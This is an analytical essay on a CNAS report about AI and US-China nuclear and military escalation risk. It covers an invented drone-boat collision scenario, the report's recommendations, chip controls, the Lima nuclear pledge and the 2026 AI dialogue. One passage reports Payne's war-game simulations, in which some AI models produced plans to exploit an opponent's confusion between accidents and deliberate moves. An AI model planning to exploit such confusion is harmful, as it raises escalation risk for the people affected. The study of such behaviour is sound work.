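*Averting AI Armageddon*, the 2025 CNAS report by Stokes and his co-authors, treats tracking as one of the structural elements of the nuclear balance. It adds two other areas where AI and nuclear weapons meet: the nuclear command system and *entanglement*, in which conventional systems that use AI create nuclear risks. For example, an AI-planned strike could hit a radar that the attacker considers a conventional target but that also gives China warning of nuclear attack.

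They also propose three factors for judging how dangerous a given use is: what role humans keep, how far the AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favors attack or defense. These factors improve on the 2023 list of pathways because they distinguish uses that sound alike. Software that flags a possible missile launch is far less worrying if an officer reviews the alert and can check it against an independent radar. The third factor matters most for tracking, since the same advances that help one side search could help the other design better decoys.

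### A collision near Taiwan

An invented case shows how the pathways could connect. One night an American uncrewed patrol boat is following a Chinese submarine southwest of Taiwan, and a Chinese uncrewed boat has been sent to block the American boat. Each boat's software predicts that the other boat will turn. They collide, and the American boat starts to sink.

So far this is accidental escalation through the uncrewed-systems pathway. A supervisor on shore could have prevented it by ordering one boat to stop. Shugart's report recommends an agreed signal for a vessel that has lost control, which might also have helped.

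The last seconds of the American boat's data never arrive. At headquarters, an AI system trained on years of aggressive Chinese maneuvers labels the event a deliberate ramming. The error has now passed from surveillance into decision-making. A duty officer could still stop it by asking for the raw video and telling superiors that the label is a guess. Payne built a similar problem into his simulations by sometimes replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and revealing the change only to that model. Such accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. The opponent could not tell them from deliberate moves, and some models produced plans to exploit that confusion.

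China then jams radio and satellite navigation around the wreck so that American drones can't retrieve it. Beijing intends the jamming to be local and temporary, but American commanders see their links failing near Taiwan and suspect the start of a larger attack on their command network, so they disperse aircraft and ready missiles. This is inadvertent escalation through the command pathway. A hotline call could end the crisis if China answered, but Shugart's report describes Beijing as treating military hotlines as a reward for good American behavior, so they may be least available when relations are worst.

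Deliberate escalation happens when a leader sees these preparations and decides to strike before the other side does. Only the leader, or advisers willing to object, can stop that. The best argument against striking would be that nobody has died. The two countries have let such an incident go before. In December 2016, a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines, and Beijing returned it five days later.

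After the two boats collide, people make every decision that escalates the crisis. Software could make some of those decisions if either government had allowed it to return fire or launch attacks without approval, so the degree of automation in the response matters more here than the autonomy of the boats. CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game on encounters between uncrewed systems. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the expert players concluded the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own drones even if China refused to join or cheated.

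### How AI could calm a crisis

Horowitz argues that AI could give leaders more time to decide as well as less. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and staff need 10 to confirm the launch, the president has 20 minutes to decide. Software that cut the confirmation to 4 minutes would give the president 26. Algorithms also don't get tired or angry. Shugart's report names human error as the most common cause of collisions at sea, and good navigation software might have kept the two boats near Taiwan apart. The report also describes drones as a stabilizing "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a way to show resolve or absorb an attack without anyone dying.

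AI could prevent some false alarms but make others harder to catch, as the best-known case suggests. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided that the report was wrong. Better software might never have raised the alarm. But engineers would have to train a modern system largely on simulated attacks because there are no real ones, and an officer who trusted it more than Petrov trusted his might not overrule it.

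Horowitz expects the danger to change as people gain experience with AI. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and the technology is safest once their trust matches its performance. He also thinks armed forces will be careful with nuclear systems because they want weapons that work and stay under their control. He acknowledges there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the matter.

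Horowitz predicts that the less confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the more likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is a partial precedent. By most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. If Horowitz is right, American progress in tracking Chinese missiles could push Beijing towards automated warning and faster launch, even if the tracking never became good enough for a first strike.

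## What the report advised, how it was received and what governments did

If American progress in AI can push China towards riskier automation, the United States can't make itself safe just by getting ahead. Stokes and Sullivan therefore advise it to compete and negotiate with China at the same time. Some of this was already US policy when the report came out in July 2023, and the executive summary presents the advice as building on steps the government had taken. There is no public evidence that the report caused any later policy, even where the two match.

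### The nine recommendations

The summary that CNAS published describes three kinds of response and then lists nine recommendations without sorting them. Most are easy to place. Two concern limiting China while building American capability:

- Act boldly to slow China's AI for military use and domestic repression, but narrowly enough to avoid "self-defeating steps".
- Keep US military AI at the cutting edge.

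One is mainly about managing military AI responsibly:

- Develop, promote and follow norms and good practice for its use.

Four are diplomatic:

- Work on military AI with allies, partners and multilateral institutions.
- Negotiate confidence-building measures on military AI with China.
- Keep trying to agree on general US-China arrangements for managing crises, despite the poor results so far.
- Make military AI a central part of talks with China on nuclear weapons and strategic stability.

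The last two support all the others:

- Reduce dangers that AI doesn't cause but could make worse through its speed and unpredictability.
- Give priority to intelligence on China's military AI and to net assessment, which means judging how the two sides' forces would fare against each other.

AI could make some military habits more dangerous, such as flying fighters very close to another country's patrol aircraft. Pilots did this long before AI, but faster machines would leave less time to avoid a collision. An agreement to keep a greater distance would help regardless of what software the aircraft carried.

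For the commission, Stokes cut the list to five recommendations and added detail. He wanted the Pentagon to reform how it buys technology and, in some cases, to fund future systems ahead of mature ones. He recognized that taking money from today's ships and aircraft weakens deterrence now in order to strengthen it in 5 to 15 years. He also asked intelligence agencies to find out what data China can get for training combat AI, such as records from Russian weapons used in Ukraine and Syria. The rest of the advice depends on this work, because a government may impose needlessly broad controls if it overestimates the PLA's AI, or see no need for talks if it underestimates it.

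### Three subjects for talks

In his testimony, Stokes suggested three early topics for talks with Beijing. The first was a "risk hierarchy", a ranking of military uses of AI by how dangerous they are. Software that schedules truck repairs would presumably rank near the bottom, and software with a role in launching nuclear weapons at the top. A shared ranking would let negotiators focus on the few uses that could start a war. But each side fears different things. Beijing might rank American AI for tracking mobile missiles near the top, while Washington might consider it ordinary intelligence work. Learning that the two rankings differ would still be useful, because inadvertent escalation starts with that kind of disagreement.

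His second topic was an exchange of selected information about how each military tests its AI. Each country benefits if the other's software works, since a malfunctioning Chinese drone, for example, could kill Americans. But test results also show an opponent where a system fails. A workable exchange would probably cover test methods, such as how many simulated encounters a drone boat must pass before it goes to sea, but not the results for any particular weapon.

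The third was how to carry out the principle that humans always stay involved in actions related to nuclear weapons. Stokes asked for implementation because the principle alone does not specify which actions it covers.

Some Chinese scholars have similar ideas. In June 2026 Tsinghua University in Beijing published a collection of essays, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). One contributor, Qi Haotian, suggests hotlines and, perhaps later, limited sharing of testing practices. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019 and have published three reports on terminology alone, which suggests that a shared risk ranking might take a long time.

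### Constraining a rival while negotiating with it

The report's advice would be difficult to carry out because Washington would be asking Beijing to accept limits on a technology while trying to stop Beijing from getting it. Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that any proposed limit was another way to keep them behind. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes that treating China only as a strategic rival risks "narrowing the space for practical cooperation".

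Stokes and Sullivan recommend keeping the controls narrow, and in his testimony Stokes adds that expectations for the talks should be modest. He says controls should be coordinated with allies and take account of markets, because most AI innovation comes from companies. The reasoning for narrow controls seems to be that if China can still buy technology for its hospitals and factories, it has less reason to see the controls as an attack on its economy, and American firms keep their customers.

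Keeping the controls narrow is hard because the chips that train a model to read medical scans can also train one to recognize warships, and China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to move technology from one use to the other. Stokes also supported "aggressive" semiconductor controls, investment restrictions and sanctions on organizations tied to the PLA, and he wanted Washington to update them as China found ways around them. But closing each workaround makes the controls a little broader, and neither the executive summary nor the testimony explains how to tell when they are no longer narrow.

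Modest expectations for U.S.-China talks on military AI are easier to defend. Stokes and Daniel Remler, also of CNAS, wrote in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that talks can at best help prevent AI from setting off crises and help leaders stop a slide into war. Neither goal requires trust or an end to the rivalry. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 while both were building missiles, and Qi cites that history as a model.

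Stokes and Remler also address one objection from American critics, that talks encourage Washington to accommodate Beijing. They reply that a diplomatic channel can strengthen deterrence by carrying firm messages, including warnings about how the United States would respond to particular acts. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection if Beijing treats hotlines as a reward, as Shugart's report describes, because it may then ask for concessions before using them.

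The other objection is that an agreement would bind the United States more than China. Stokes and Remler concede that Beijing has a poor record of keeping bilateral commitments, citing a 2015 cybersecurity deal. They reply that Washington already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behavior without giving up capabilities. If American commanders would never let software launch a nuclear weapon, for example, the United States loses nothing by promising that, even if China cheats. But the argument doesn't work for a promise to forgo something useful, such as AI that tracks missile launchers, because nobody has a good way to check software. The reply therefore supports a short list of commitments that require little sacrifice, but gives little support to arms control in the usual sense.

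### Reception

The report drew modest attention, mainly a news story in the South China Morning Post and an invitation to Stokes from the congressional commission. The commission's first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that would match or exceed people at most mental work. Stokes, who favored a cautious approach, had not proposed anything similar.

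Critical reviews are scarce, and so are direct replies from China. The Tsinghua essays cover much of the same ground, but they are better read as a parallel argument than as a response. The lack of criticism doesn't show that readers agreed with the report. Think-tank reports rarely get the detailed reviews that academic books do, and this one forecasts mostly gradual change, which gives critics little to dispute.

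Stokes kept writing about the subject. In November 2025, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, he, Scharre and Josh Wallin published an opinion article in Breaking Defense, *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*. They urged the administration to help allies build compatible military AI, lead on international norms and work with China where interests overlap.

### Chip controls

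Washington had imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, nine months before the report came out. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford forum on the May 2026 summit, noted that the Trump administration later eased some of them, including those on Nvidia's H200. By November 2026, the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he attributes a "paucity of orders" from China to its effort to build its own chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power.

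This record only partly matches the report's advice. Licensing an older chip while blocking newer ones is narrower than a total ban, but it restricts chips by generation, whereas the report recommended targeting military and repressive uses. The PLA has asked for Nvidia chips in its procurement notices, and a license for a civilian buyer doesn't guarantee that the chips stay with that buyer.

Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expected more American curbs and said these would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, the controls may be self-defeating in the way the report warned. But China's low orders for the H200 suggest that it wants its own chips even when it can buy American ones, so looser controls might not slow its move to self-sufficiency much.

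The controls haven't prevented diplomacy. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the November restrictions. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts told CNA that the restrictions could test the détente. No one can know whether Xi would have offered more without them.

### Norms for responsible use

The United States had also started on this before the report, with Pentagon guidelines on responsible AI in 2021 and an update to its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

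In February 2023 the State Department introduced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It is a nonbinding statement that military AI should comply with international law and have safeguards against accidents, unintended bias and unintended escalation. When Stokes testified a year later, 47 states had endorsed it. Stokes and Remler put the number in May 2026 at 54, not counting the United States. Most endorsers therefore joined within the first year, and few have joined since.

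The number of endorsements is weak evidence of how armed forces behave. Beijing has promoted its own documents, including a position paper on regulating military AI and the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Qi considers the American and Chinese principles compatible in spirit, and both do call for human control and safe, reliable systems. The overlap may exist because the principles are general enough for almost any government to accept.

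The second Trump administration has done less at home. According to Stokes, Scharre and Wallin, its AI Action Plan of July 2025 concentrated on the private sector and mostly left out norms for military use, although it called for military AI to be "secure and reliable". In May 2025, the Pentagon made deep cuts to its weapons-testing office. This went against the report's advice, since good practice depends on people who can run the tests.

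### The nuclear pledge

The advice most clearly matched later events on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such agreement between the two countries and followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear talks, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

Stokes had told the commission nine months earlier that the two governments should work on this principle, but the US government had already made a similar promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In October 2024, a Biden memorandum barred the use of AI to get around launch procedures. France and Britain have issued similar statements.

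The pledge covers the final decision but leaves out most of what leads up to it. Suppose an AI system reports 40 incoming missiles, a second system recommends a response, and the president has six minutes to approve it. If the president approves, a human has made the decision, as the pledge requires, but has relied on software at every step. Qi likewise writes that AI is "embedded" at many points in complex systems, so keeping it out of the final decision isn't enough. Sun Chenghao, another contributor, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He would break those systems into individual steps, look for the risk in each, and agree on red lines.

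Stokes and Remler want experts from both governments to do this kind of detailed work. Stokes, Scharre and Wallin, like Sun, would also extend the pledge to other nuclear powers. Getting more countries to sign would be easier than agreeing on the details, but the details would do more to prevent a false alarm from leading to a launch.

### The AI dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China raised AI again when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the leaders didn't discuss it in depth, and by early May 2026 there had been no follow-up. Trump and Xi agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI at their summit in Beijing later that month.

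At the summit, the two governments also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by the phrase. The same ambiguity had made Stokes and Sullivan wary of the term "strategic stability" in 2023.

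On 20 September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York, where the United States proposed a way to report AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed only that the teams had discussed AI. Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

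The memorandum is close to the report's recommendation on general crisis management. It is unclear whether the dialogue covers military AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the key sentences from both governments, which mention AI's "risks and benefits" and AI incidents, but not armed forces. The sentences are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI". The officials leading the New York talks handle finance and trade. Both sides could still choose to send a message about a drone through a channel for incidents that affect national security.

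The next exchange was due in November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun and that the two governments were building direct channels to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He could have meant either preparations or a formal meeting, and neither government appears to have published an account of a November session.

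Qi proposes that such a channel be used only to establish whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, not to settle blame or solve the crisis. Each side would fill in a short template stating when the problem occurred, what it affected, how confident officials are about the cause, any signs of deception, and what they are doing to contain it. After the invented collision near Taiwan, American commanders could have read in such a message that the jamming was meant to be local. They might not have believed it, but they would have had a second explanation to weigh against the AI system's label of deliberate ramming. Stokes and Remler use almost the same case, a collision between two countries' autonomous drone ships, to argue for talks.

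Analysts agree less on where to start. Stokes and Remler call military AI "the most tractable issue" because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation, whereas the two compete over markets and distrust each other on misuse. Sun would build on existing principles in the military field "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues", and he sees more room for cooperation on civilian risks. So far, the two governments have followed Sun's order more closely. They have held a broad dialogue and agreed on a general military principle, but have not announced any talks between military AI experts.

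That principle came out of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November 2026. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version might not cover a drone boat that returns fire on its own, as the first would, because a patrol boat's shot is hardly a major operation. Governments are unlikely to let software start a war even without such an agreement.

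Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, which is broader than either of Bessent's versions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding goes further than the Lima pledge by covering conventional forces, as Stokes and Remler had urged in May. But nobody has published a text, and the Lima pledge's sentence about human involvement left much open. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
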